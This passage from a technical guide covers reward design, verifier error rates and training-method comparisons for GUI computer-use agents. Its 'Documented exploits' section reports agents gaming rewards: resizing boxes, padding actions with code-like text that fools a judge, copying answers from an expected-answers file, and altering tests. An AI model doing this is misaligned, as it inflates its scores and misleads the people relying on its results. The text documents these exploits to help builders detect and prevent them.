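Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, correct the reward for known error rates. Their judge sees the instruction and the final screenshot and gives a reward *r̃* of 0 or 1. Since its average reward is *s* for a success and *f* for a failure, the corrected reward is

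$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - f}{s - f}$$

With the rates above, an accepted attempt receives a reward of 1.125 and a rejected one receives −0.125, so the average reward is exactly 1 for successful attempts and exactly 0 for failed ones. Across three desktop benchmarks, agents trained with corrected rewards had a success rate 5.1 points higher than agents trained with the judge's raw verdicts.

That result does not carry over to GRPO. The researchers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which doesn't require a group of attempts at the same task. The correction only subtracts one constant and divides by another, and GRPO's standardisation cancels both. The correction also assumes that *s* and *f* stay fixed, which stops being true once the agent learns which failures pass.

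### How often model judges are wrong

Many builders use a vision-language model as the judge because it needs no task-specific program. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 such judges on 1,019 attempts from the web, phones, Ubuntu and Windows. Three people labelled each attempt independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Each judge received the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions. The last column below gives the result of applying the precision formula to the measured rates.

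| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Failures among accepted attempts, if 10% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 83% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest overall accuracy, at 89.7%. GPT-5.2 ranked fifteenth, but it would give a weak agent slightly cleaner rewards because it is stricter. However, it also misses more than a quarter of the agent's successes, which are already rare.

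Across all the judges, false acceptances outnumbered false rejections by three to one. The most common error was accepting an incomplete task. In a set of 284 difficult attempts, 70% were failures. The best judge was right on 69.7% of the attempts, about the same as rejecting every attempt. Qwen3-VL-30B detected only 1.5% of the failures.

Sun and colleagues attribute this leniency to judges relying on the agent's own account. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while altering the screenshots changed only 5–7%. But removing the reasoning alone lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, compared with 7.2 for removing both. Much of the text's value therefore comes from the record of actions, and the experiment is only indirect evidence that judges believe the agent's false claims.

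Combining the verdicts of several judges doesn't help much, because they tend to misjudge the same attempts. A majority vote of the top three gained about one point over the best single judge. Rerunning a judge on the same attempts, with some randomness in its output, changed 6–9% of its verdicts.

Cost further limits the choice of judge. A modest training run of 200 updates, with 16 tasks per update and 16 rollouts per task, needs 51,200 verdicts. Sun and colleagues estimate that these verdicts would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 with GPT-5.5. They therefore trained a 9-billion-parameter judge, OS-Shepherd, on nearly 100,000 examples on which stronger judges agreed. Training raised the share of failures it caught from 59.9% to 86.0% but lowered the share of successes it accepted from 98.9% to 86.6%. Judging the same run with OS-Shepherd would cost about $68.

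### Letting the verifier probe the system

A screenshot may not show whether the agent saved a file or changed a setting. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a verifier called VAGEN that can investigate. It works in three stages and stops as soon as it has enough evidence:

1. It looks at the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. The summary leaves out the agent's plans and analysis, which are often mistaken.
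2. If the result is unclear, it opens earlier screenshots of its choice.
3. If it still can't tell, it examines the live system by running commands or operating the interface. In the phone example, it could open the cart.

The researchers tested it on UI-TARS-1.5-7B's attempts at 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks, using human labels as the standard. All the verifiers in the table used Claude Sonnet 4.5. ZeroGUI reads only screenshots, while ProRe probes the system but makes less use of the recorded attempt.

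| Verifier | Precision | Successes accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI | 76.6% | 79.4% | 86.7% |
| ProRe | 80.2% | 81.7% | 88.4% |
| VAGEN | 88.5% | 90.1% | 93.4% |

These percentages imply that VAGEN accepted about 13 of some 250 failures, and ZeroGUI about 27.

The benchmark's hand-written scripts for checking the final state also made many errors. They counted 81 successes, while the published figures imply that people found about 111. The scripts must have rejected at least 30 successful attempts, more than a quarter of all successes.

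More accurate verdicts also trained a better agent. GRPO on 6,000 generated tasks raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN as the reward and to 30.5% with ProRe, a difference of about 14 tasks. Most of the benefit of probing came from VAGEN's ability to operate the interface. Without that ability, its agreement with the scripts fell from 85.0% to 80.9%, while removing only the command-line tools lowered it by half a point.

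VAGEN averages 15 steps per verdict on these attempts, so using it as a training reward takes a lot of compute. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains the verifier to choose what to check and when to stop. A 1-billion-parameter judge trained this way outperformed much larger models that relied on prompts alone.

### Programs that miss the one wrong number

Programs are cheaper to run than model judges and always give the same verdict on the same result. But *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows that programs can fail to check the most important part of a task. The team at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data, had coding models write 603 checks for office work, all of which gave full marks to the correct reference answer. The researchers then changed the most important number in the finished document for each of 38 tasks.

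None of the 38 checks rejected the corrupted document. Twenty-five gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the error but averaged it with many other items, so their scores fell by only 0.4–10.7%.

GRPO can magnify even such a small drop if the attempts differ in nothing else. But if a correct document loses 1% for its formatting and another loses only 0.4% for a wrong total, training will favour the document with the wrong total. Shi and colleagues recommend a hard gate, which gives no reward if a crucial fact is wrong, with partial credit for the rest.

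Other weak checks gave a blank template or an unedited file over 80%. One model judge scored three identical copies of a document 0, 0.125 and 0.175. Another gave a perfect financial memo only 0.5 because its software had not extracted the charts, yet it marked as correct the chart items it couldn't see.

### Separating the reward writer from the environment builder

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Gym*, address a cause of weak checks. If one coding agent prepares the finished example and also writes the reward, the program may check the steps used to build the example instead of the task. They therefore split the work:

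1. One agent sets up two virtual machines, one in the starting state and one with the task completed.
2. A second agent writes the reward program. It sees the instruction and both machines, but not the first agent's scripts or files.
3. A coordinating agent sends the work back for revision until the program can tell the two states apart.
4. Language models vote on whether the task is clear, feasible and hard to exploit. A capable agent then attempts it, to confirm that it is solvable and that the reward follows success.

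This produced 32,112 tasks in 110 environments. Training on about a third of them raised the OSWorld-Verified score of a 35-billion-parameter model from 54.5% to 62.1%, and that of a 397-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 72.6%. On WebArena, whose sites were not in the training data, the models gained 3.7 and 2.0 points, respectively.

In three runs with the smaller model, reward and benchmark scores did not diverge as they do in reward hacking. This is encouraging, but without a comparison run it doesn't show how much the separation between the two agents contributed. The largest runs also used only one random seed.

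Distinguishing the finished state from the starting state is also an easy test. A program that checks only for a Xiaomi 14 in the cart would pass, but it would also accept a black phone when the task asks for another colour. The later attempts by a capable agent might expose this error, but only if it sometimes chose the wrong colour. A third machine with a black phone in the cart would test for this error directly.

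### Documented exploits

An early case involved models that locate a button by drawing a box around it. *GUI-G1* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that models could increase two common rewards by changing the size of the box. A reward for hitting the target encouraged smaller boxes, and one based on box area encouraged larger ones. The paper added a constraint on box size to the reward. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) instead has the model predict a point and rewards the model if the point lands inside the target, so there is no box size to manipulate. More finely graded rewards gave similar results.

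*BTL-UI* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a problem with rewarding an action's type and its details separately. If each is worth half the reward and 60% of the recorded actions are clicks, an agent that always clicks averages 0.3 per step even if it never finds the right button. *BTL-UI* avoids this by giving a reward only when both parts are correct.

On recorded phone tasks, their full method had a step accuracy of 69.2%, against 65.4% for ordinary RL. But it also added training data and a reward for finding relevant areas of the screen, so the gain can't be attributed to the all-or-nothing rule. Under this rule, a group in which no action is completely right gives GRPO no training signal. They also describe the exploit without measuring how often it occurred.

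*Gaia2* (2026) documents an exploit during live training, though its agent calls software tools instead of clicking. In search tasks that required a single write action, the agent learned to fill that action with text resembling increasingly complex code. This text caused the language model judging the answer to accept wrong results. Adding a general check of the answer's style stopped the exploit.

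Shi and colleagues found that a desktop agent, asked to write two financial risk reports, opened the file containing the expected answers and copied them word for word. The reports passed a check of the final documents and would have passed a stricter comparison too. The remedy is to keep the answer file out of the agent's reach and to review how the agent got its result.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) studies coding agents that pass tests by retrieving the original solution or changing the tests themselves. It argues that securing the starting environment does not prevent every shortcut, because some arise from how the agent chooses to look for information.

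### Long attempts carry more weight

Correct verdicts can still have harmful effects if some attempts count more than others. GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. If training then averages over all the steps in a batch, attempt *i* has a weight proportional to

$$T_i A_i$$

where *T<sub>i</sub>* is its number of steps and *A<sub>i</sub>* its advantage. An agent that wanders through the settings and buys the white phone in 18 steps therefore has twice the influence of one that takes nine.

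Wang and colleagues came across this effect when they removed features that the training tasks did not need, such as a stopwatch in tasks about alarms. The success rate in the full simulator rose from 51.6% to 56.1%, and all of the net gain came from tasks in apps that had not been changed.

To find out why, they continued training one partly trained model in four ways, then tested the resulting models on 153 episodes of tasks used in its earlier training but not in the continuation. Before the continuation, the model solved 81 of them. For the second column, they divided each attempt's weight by its number of steps so that every attempt counted equally.

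| Apps during continued training | Every step counts equally | Every attempt counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 62 | 80 |
| Unneeded features removed | 80 | 70 |

With ordinary weighting, training in the full apps reduced the agent's successes from 81 to 62. The agent failed 24 episodes it had previously completed, 21 of which now ended in loops, and completed five it had previously failed. Weighting attempts equally prevented almost all of the loss. With ordinary weighting, removing features from the apps led to 18 more successes than training in the full apps, but with equal weighting it led to ten fewer.

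The researchers think the extra features allowed long detours that still ended in success, and that training reinforced this wandering, which then spread to tasks the agent could already do. The weights fit this explanation, since long successes made up more of the total in the full apps. But equalising only the successful attempts raised the score from 62 to just 64, and equalising only the failed ones raised it to 66. Equalising both, only on the tasks with removable features, raised it to 79. Long successes therefore can't be the whole cause.

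Equal weighting isn't always better either. It lowered the score from 80 to 70 when the features were absent. The experiment used only one 4-billion-parameter model and one simulator, so it's worth testing both weightings.

Gu and colleagues' method gives shorter successes more weight. It averages the change in probability over the steps of each path, which avoids multiplying by length. Their 8-billion-parameter model beat one trained with REAL, an earlier method, by 2.7 points on OSWorld. Both methods use the same basic loss, so the loss can't explain the gain, but the milder treatment of late failures might.

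### Auditing the reward

An audit measures the verifier's error rates on the agent's own attempts. Published rates are a poor substitute because they depend on the tasks and on how an agent fails. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) did a similar audit for code, checking 873 attempts that another team had used as training data. In 19.4% of them, the code passed its tests but behaved wrongly in a case that the task described.

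Before training, the builder can proceed as follows:

1. **Test the verifier on prepared results.** It should accept the white phone by search and by the catalogue. It should reject an untouched cart, a black phone, two white phones and a changed delivery address. *Gaia2* tests its verifier in a similar way, by altering correct actions so that they either stay valid or become wrong.
2. **Run the SFT model and sample by verdict.** For example, take 100 accepted and 100 rejected attempts, spread across apps and task lengths. A purely random sample of 200 would contain only about 36 accepted attempts in the base-rate example.
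3. **Have people label the attempts without seeing the verdicts.** They should record whether the agent reached the goal, whether it changed anything else, which route it took, and whether it found its answer in the app. Sun and colleagues count an answer as a failure if the agent merely guessed it, even if it is right. At least two people should label each attempt, with a third to settle disagreements.
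4. **Calculate the error rates.**

Because the sample contains equal numbers of accepted and rejected attempts, the rates need reweighting. Let *a* be the share of all attempts that the verifier accepts, *q<sub>A</sub>* the share of accepted attempts that people label as successes, and *q<sub>R</sub>* the same share among rejected attempts. Then

$$p = a\,q_A + (1-a)\,q_R, \qquad f = \frac{a(1-q_A)}{1-p}, \qquad 1-s = \frac{(1-a)\,q_R}{p}$$

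where *f* is the false acceptance rate and 1 − *s* the false rejection rate. If the verifier accepts 18% of attempts, half of those are successes, and 1.2% of the rejected ones are too, this gives back the rates of 10% in the earlier example.

False rejections are harder to measure when success is rare. One success among 100 rejected attempts is compatible with a false rejection rate from almost zero to about 33%. The builder may need to label several hundred rejected attempts or use an easier set of tasks. Careful labelling is also slow. Sun and colleagues spent about 800 hours on their 1,019 attempts, or 47 minutes each, though short phone tasks should take less.

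During training, the builder should repeat the sampling at regular intervals with the current agent. The builder should also take a second, targeted sample of the attempts most likely to reveal a problem, such as those with the largest advantages, the longest successful ones, and those on which another verifier disagrees. Because these attempts are not representative, the builder should exclude them when calculating error rates.

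The false acceptance rate is a better warning than precision, because precision should rise as the agent improves. If the agent's true success rate rises from 10% to 40% and the verifier's error rates stay the same, failures should fall from half of accepted attempts to 14%. If failures still make up half of accepted attempts, the false acceptance rate has risen from 10% to 60%.

It is also worth calculating how much of the positive training signal goes to failures:

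$$\frac{\sum_{i \in F,\; A_i > 0} T_i A_i}{\sum_{A_i > 0} T_i A_i}$$

where *F* is the set of attempts that people label as failures. Suppose the verifier accepts a real success of nine steps and a failure of 20 steps, with equal advantages. Half of the accepted attempts are failures, but the failure receives 69% of the positive weight. If every attempt counts equally, the builder should leave out *T<sub>i</sub>*.

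When the false acceptance rate rises by more than sampling error can explain, the builder should pause training and look for what the accepted failures have in common. After repairing the verifier, they should run it on the stored attempts, add the exploit to the prepared tests, and resume from a checkpoint saved before the exploit became common.

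## Choosing a training method and testing the gain

A builder with an audited reward still has to choose an update method. DPO can train on stored preference pairs without reopening the app, while PPO and GRPO, in the form compared here, learn from live rollouts.

| Requirement | DPO on stored pairs | PPO on live rollouts | GRPO on live rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resettable environment | Not for training, though collecting the pairs may need one | Yes | Yes, and all attempts in a group must start from the same state |
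| Verifier | One judgment per pair, before training | A verdict on every rollout | A verdict on every rollout |
| Extra model | Reference policy | Value model | None, unless there is a KL penalty |
| Computing time | Low, with no new rollouts | High, with new rollouts throughout | High, with several new rollouts per task |
| Risky actions | Training carries out none | Mistakes take effect in the app | Mistakes take effect in the app |

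The value model in PPO predicts how much reward the agent will go on to earn from each situation. In the simplest version, the advantage of an action is

$$A_t = R - V(s_t)$$

where *R* is the final reward and *V*(*s<sub>t</sub>*) is the prediction just before the action. Suppose the value model predicts 0.8 at the phone's list of options and 0.1 once the agent has selected black. If the attempt fails, the tap on "black" gets −0.8 and the tap on "OK" after it gets only −0.1, whereas GRPO would penalise both equally. PPO can also learn from a single attempt at a task. But it needs an accurate value model, and it still penalises correct early steps. If the prediction on the home page was 0.5, opening search gets −0.5. *Android Coach* (2026) ran both methods on eight GPUs with the same verifier. PPO needed a value model trained in advance, while GRPO used groups of four attempts.

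DPO's main advantage is that it can reuse old data, including attempts by other models. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that when DPO does this, a lower loss does not guarantee a higher reward. DPO's training steps are also much faster than GRPO's. When Chen and Yuille trained a 9-billion-parameter customer-service agent, a step with their version of DPO took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, while a GRPO step took 13.6 times as long.

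Builders can also use the methods in sequence. *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) adds live RL after SFT and RL on stored data, because agents trained only on stored data often failed on new layouts.

### Three methods from one starting point

*MedUIGym* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO, PPO and GRPO from the same SFT checkpoint. Its environment simulates a hospital's electronic record system. The agent reads screenshots and uses a mouse and keyboard to look up test results, find groups of patients and enter orders. Each task runs in isolation, so a wrong order can't affect other tasks or a real patient.

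They trained two sizes of Qwen3.5, an open general model. SFT used successful attempts at tasks from a pool of 2,000. A separate set of 2,000 tasks supplied one preference pair per task for DPO and the rewards for PPO and GRPO. The internal scores below come from new tasks in the eight collections used for training, and the external scores from nine other collections. Each collection counts equally in the average.

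| Training | 4B, internal | 4B, external | 9B, internal | 9B, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 13.1 | 6.8 | 13.1 |
| SFT | 10.4 | 12.2 | 13.7 | 18.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | 14.1 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 18.6 |
| SFT, then PPO | 11.2 | 12.7 | 15.2 | 18.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 16.0 | 18.6 | 20.0 | 22.2 |

GRPO has the highest average in every column, but its internal lead over DPO comes from one collection, MedInsider, and the ranking changes when that collection is separated from the other seven. MedInsider gives partial credit for the share of required targets the agent completes, while the others count only whole tasks.

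| Training | 4B, MedInsider | 4B, mean of other seven | 9B, MedInsider | 9B, mean of other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.9 | 9.7 | 9.2 | 14.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.3 | 14.5 | 14.2 | 18.6 |
| SFT, then PPO | 21.3 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 15.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 41.2 | 12.3 | 39.6 | 17.2 |

For the 9-billion-parameter model, MedInsider adds about 3.2 points to GRPO's lead over DPO, and the other seven collections take back about 1.2.

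Partial credit probably helped GRPO because, like a milestone reward, it can rank attempts even when none succeeds. A stored preference pair can also rank one incomplete attempt above another, but it doesn't change as the agent improves. Partial credit can't be the whole explanation, because PPO used the same rewards and reached only 13.6% on MedInsider with the larger model.

DPO's advantage on the other seven collections is also fragile at this size because it comes entirely from EHRStruct Synthea, a set of queries on synthetic records, where DPO scored 52.0% and GRPO 41.6%. Over the remaining six, DPO averaged 13.0 and GRPO 13.1. But with the 4-billion-parameter model, DPO beat GRPO on six of the seven.

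Two collections also account for most of GRPO's external gain over SFT with the larger model. On a set of outcome predictions, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.8%. On MedAgentBench v2, which includes entering orders, success rose from 13.7% to 25.3%. But the untrained model scored 24.0% there, so GRPO mostly restored a skill that SFT had damaged. The smaller model also fell from 33.3% to 12.7% after SFT and returned to 33.0% after GRPO. DPO left both models below their SFT scores on these tasks.

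The methods started from the same checkpoint and used the same second-stage tasks, but they may not have used equal amounts of experience or computing. Qiao and colleagues do not report the number of rollouts, the computing time, the training settings or any repeat runs. With eight attempts per task, one pass of GRPO over 2,000 tasks would use 16,000 attempts, whereas 2,000 DPO pairs contain 4,000 examples. DPO might have done better with more pairs, and PPO with different settings.

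### Is there a second comparison?

There seems to be no other published comparison of DPO and live GRPO starting from the same checkpoint on GUI tasks. The closest is Chen and Yuille's customer-service test, in which the model calls tools rather than operating a screen. With their 9-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 40.0% and their DPO method 41.4%, a gap well within the variation between seeds. DPO led by about 3 points at both smaller model sizes. They did not run GRPO on their web tasks because the recorded data lacked the rewards GRPO needs.

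Evidence on PPO is also thin. PPO had the lowest success rate of the RL methods that *Succeed or Learn Slowly* (2025) tested on AndroidWorld. However, it was the only one that learned solely from the current agent's attempts, without reusing earlier successes, so its low success rate may be due more to the lack of reuse than to PPO itself.

### Where the agent still fails after DPO

An average score can rise while the agent keeps failing at the same point in a task. *GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) looks for such points by grouping recorded screens by function. Two product pages with different layouts count as the same functional screen if both let the user buy the item. Across eight agents and six apps and websites, the worst fifth of these functional screens accounted for an average of 60.4% of failures.

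They also compared UI-TARS-7B after SFT with the version after DPO on three phone apps. The rank correlation below is 1 if both versions have the same order of screens from most to fewest failures. The overlap is the number of screens in both versions' worst fifth divided by the number in either version's worst fifth.

| App | Functional screens | Rank correlation | Overlap of worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
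| Maps | 12 | 0.972 | 0.333 |
| Kitchen Stories | 7 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| CNN | 7 | 0.863 | 1.000 |
| Mean | – | 0.913 | 0.778 |

After DPO, the agent therefore still failed at largely the same screens, though the mix changed somewhat in Maps. One of the worst Maps screens after SFT was the route map, where the agent often chose the wrong target. After DPO, the search for a starting location replaced it among the worst screens, with errors such as typing the wrong place.

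The rank correlation can be high even if DPO helped, and it would be exactly 1 if DPO had halved the failures on every screen. Some correlation is also expected because both versions faced the same recorded steps, and any agent has more chances to fail on a screen that appears often. The perfect overlaps are weaker evidence than they look, since a fifth of seven screens is only one or two.

The test also used recorded steps, so it can't show whether DPO made the agent better at recovering in a running app. Zhang and colleagues treat the result as evidence from one pair of models, not a general effect of DPO. The test is most useful for diagnosis. If "white" and "black" are still the most common confusion after DPO, the builder should check whether the training pairs cover that screen before collecting more pairs at random.

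### A test plan

The builder should fix the tasks, the step limit and the main measure before training, and use them for every version of the agent.

1. **Run whole tasks live.** Step accuracy predicts live success only loosely. The tasks must also be absent from training. *STEP* (2025) trained a DPO version of UI-TARS-7B further with live RL, and its success rose by 21.1 points on the OSWorld tasks used for training but by only 7.0 points on the whole benchmark. The percentages fit a training set of 128 tasks. In that case the agent gained 27 tasks there and about 26 overall, so the other tasks contributed nothing to the net gain.

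2. **Include tasks with several known routes.** For the phone task, the builder can count how often the agent uses search and how often the catalogue, then disable search and run the task again. An agent that has merely come to prefer search will switch to the catalogue. One that has lost the other route will fail.

3. **Report completed subtasks separately from completed tasks.** An agent that rises from two of four subtasks to three has improved, but the user still doesn't have a white phone in the cart. Averaging the two measures can hide this, as the MedInsider scores do in the internal average.

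4. **Test apps that supplied no training data.** With the 4-billion-parameter model in *MedUIGym*, SFT raised the internal average by 2.8 points and lowered the external one by 0.9.

5. **Retest skills the model had before training.** After all stages of Xue and colleagues' training, their 32-billion-parameter agent scored 68.1 instead of 78.1 on MMMU, a test of questions about images. Its score for locating elements on high-resolution professional screens fell from 57.1 to 49.8. They blame general training data that did not suit this model, and their 72-billion-parameter agent held steady on most such tests. It is therefore unclear how much, if any, of the loss came from DPO.

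6. **Repeat both training and testing.** At least three training seeds show how much the result depends on luck. Running each task several times shows whether the agent is reliable. GLM-5.3-Flash, a larger model that Qiao and colleagues tested without further training, solved 45.4% of a sample of external tasks on one attempt. It solved 78.8% at least once in 16 attempts, but only 11.3% every time. Randomness in the model's output is not the only cause, since Xue and colleagues saw results vary with delays and rendering even when that randomness was switched off.

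7. **Measure each stage alone.** The builder needs scores for the original model, after SFT and after each later stage. A further run should spend the second stage's data and computing on more SFT. Otherwise a gain from better demonstrations can pass for a gain from preferences or rewards, and most of ReachAgent's gain came before its preference training.

The last comparison can give disappointing results. *Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions* (2026) gave SFT and GRPO the same amount of data labelled by one larger model, and computed GRPO's reward by comparing single steps with those labels. *The Next Screenshot Knows* (2026) started GRPO from its SFT checkpoints. MobileWorld and AndroidLab are phone benchmarks like AndroidWorld.

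| Comparison | Benchmark | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions* | AndroidWorld | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| *Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions* | MobileWorld | 19.7% | 14.5% |
| *The Next Screenshot Knows*, 7B | AndroidWorld | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| *The Next Screenshot Knows*, 7B | AndroidLab | 29.7% | 31.9% |
| *The Next Screenshot Knows*, 8B | AndroidWorld | 59.1% | 61.4% |
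| *The Next Screenshot Knows*, 8B | AndroidLab | 39.1% | 37.4% |

GRPO helped in four of the six cases, by at most 2.3 points. *OpenMobile* (2026) also found that GRPO on single steps improved the agent at first, then levelled off without beating its SFT baseline on AndroidWorld. Yang and colleagues' larger gains show that training on recorded steps can work, but a builder shouldn't assume it will.

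The SFT checkpoint with the best score may not be the best one to continue training from. Xue and colleagues found that a long first stage often produced a model that had good supervised scores but was harder to improve later. Carrying two SFT checkpoints through the second stage is worthwhile if the budget allows.

### How many tasks a two-point gain needs

Suppose an agent succeeds on 45% of tasks after SFT and 47% after DPO. On AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, that difference is two or three tasks. If the builder tested the two versions on separate random sets of tasks, each set would need about 9,750 tasks to give an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level.

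Testing both versions on the same tasks is more efficient, because tasks that both solve or both fail don't affect the difference. Let *b* be the share of tasks that only the new version solves, *c* the share that only the old one solves, and *d* = *b* − *c* the gain. The number of tasks needed is roughly

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{b + c - d^2}{d^2}$$

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the 5% level and the 80% chance of detection.

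For a realistic level of disagreement, SFT in *MedUIGym* raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score on 10.8% of external tasks and lowered it on 5.2%, so 16% changed. A two-point gain with the same amount of change means *b* = 0.09 and *c* = 0.07:

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{0.16 - 0.0004}{0.0004} \approx 3{,}130$$

If the new version differs much less from the old one, with *b* = 0.03 and *c* = 0.01, about 780 tasks are enough. If the two versions disagree on 16% of tasks, a test with 116 tasks can reliably detect only gains of about 10 points or larger, while OSWorld's 369 tasks can reliably detect gains of about 6 points or larger.

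Published totals don't show how many tasks two versions had different outcomes on. Cai and colleagues' full method solved 80 AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 70 for GRPO alone. If the full method solved 14 tasks that GRPO alone failed, and failed 4 that GRPO alone solved, chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. If those counts were 24 and 14, it would do so about 14% of the time. Publishing the result for each task would show which case is closer to the truth.

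Testing on more tasks doesn't remove the random variation between training runs. If scores from repeated training runs of each method have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between one run of each has a standard error of 1.4 points, even with unlimited test tasks. Three runs of each reduce it to 0.8. Running the same 369 tasks nine times also doesn't replace running 3,130 different tasks. Repetition reduces the noise from individual attempts, but the result still depends on which 369 tasks the benchmark contains.

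### Choosing for common situations

These are starting points for small open models, since few of the comparisons behind them cover larger ones.

| Situation | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|
| Only recorded screens, with one action each | Clean the data and use SFT. Then try DPO with checked rejected actions, or GRPO with a small KL penalty, and keep the result only if live success improves. |
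| Mistakes could spend money, send messages or harm someone, and no safe copy of the app exists | Train with DPO on stored pairs, and have people check that each rejected action is wrong. |
| The app resets cheaply and a program can check the final state | Use SFT, then GRPO on live rollouts. Add DPO between them if good pairs already exist. |
| The app resets, but the agent almost never succeeds | Add demonstrations or easier tasks first, or pay for subtasks in a way that gives no credit for the wrong phone. |
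| The app resets, but the verifier often accepts failures | Repair the verifier before live training. In the meantime, use human judgments to build preference pairs. |
| Each attempt is slow, or the task is hard to repeat from the same state | Start with DPO. Consider PPO if there is enough data to train an accurate value model. |
| The interface changes often and live attempts are expensive | Follow Hu and colleagues' suggestion to start from demonstrations, practise in a simulator and finish with a limited amount of live training. |
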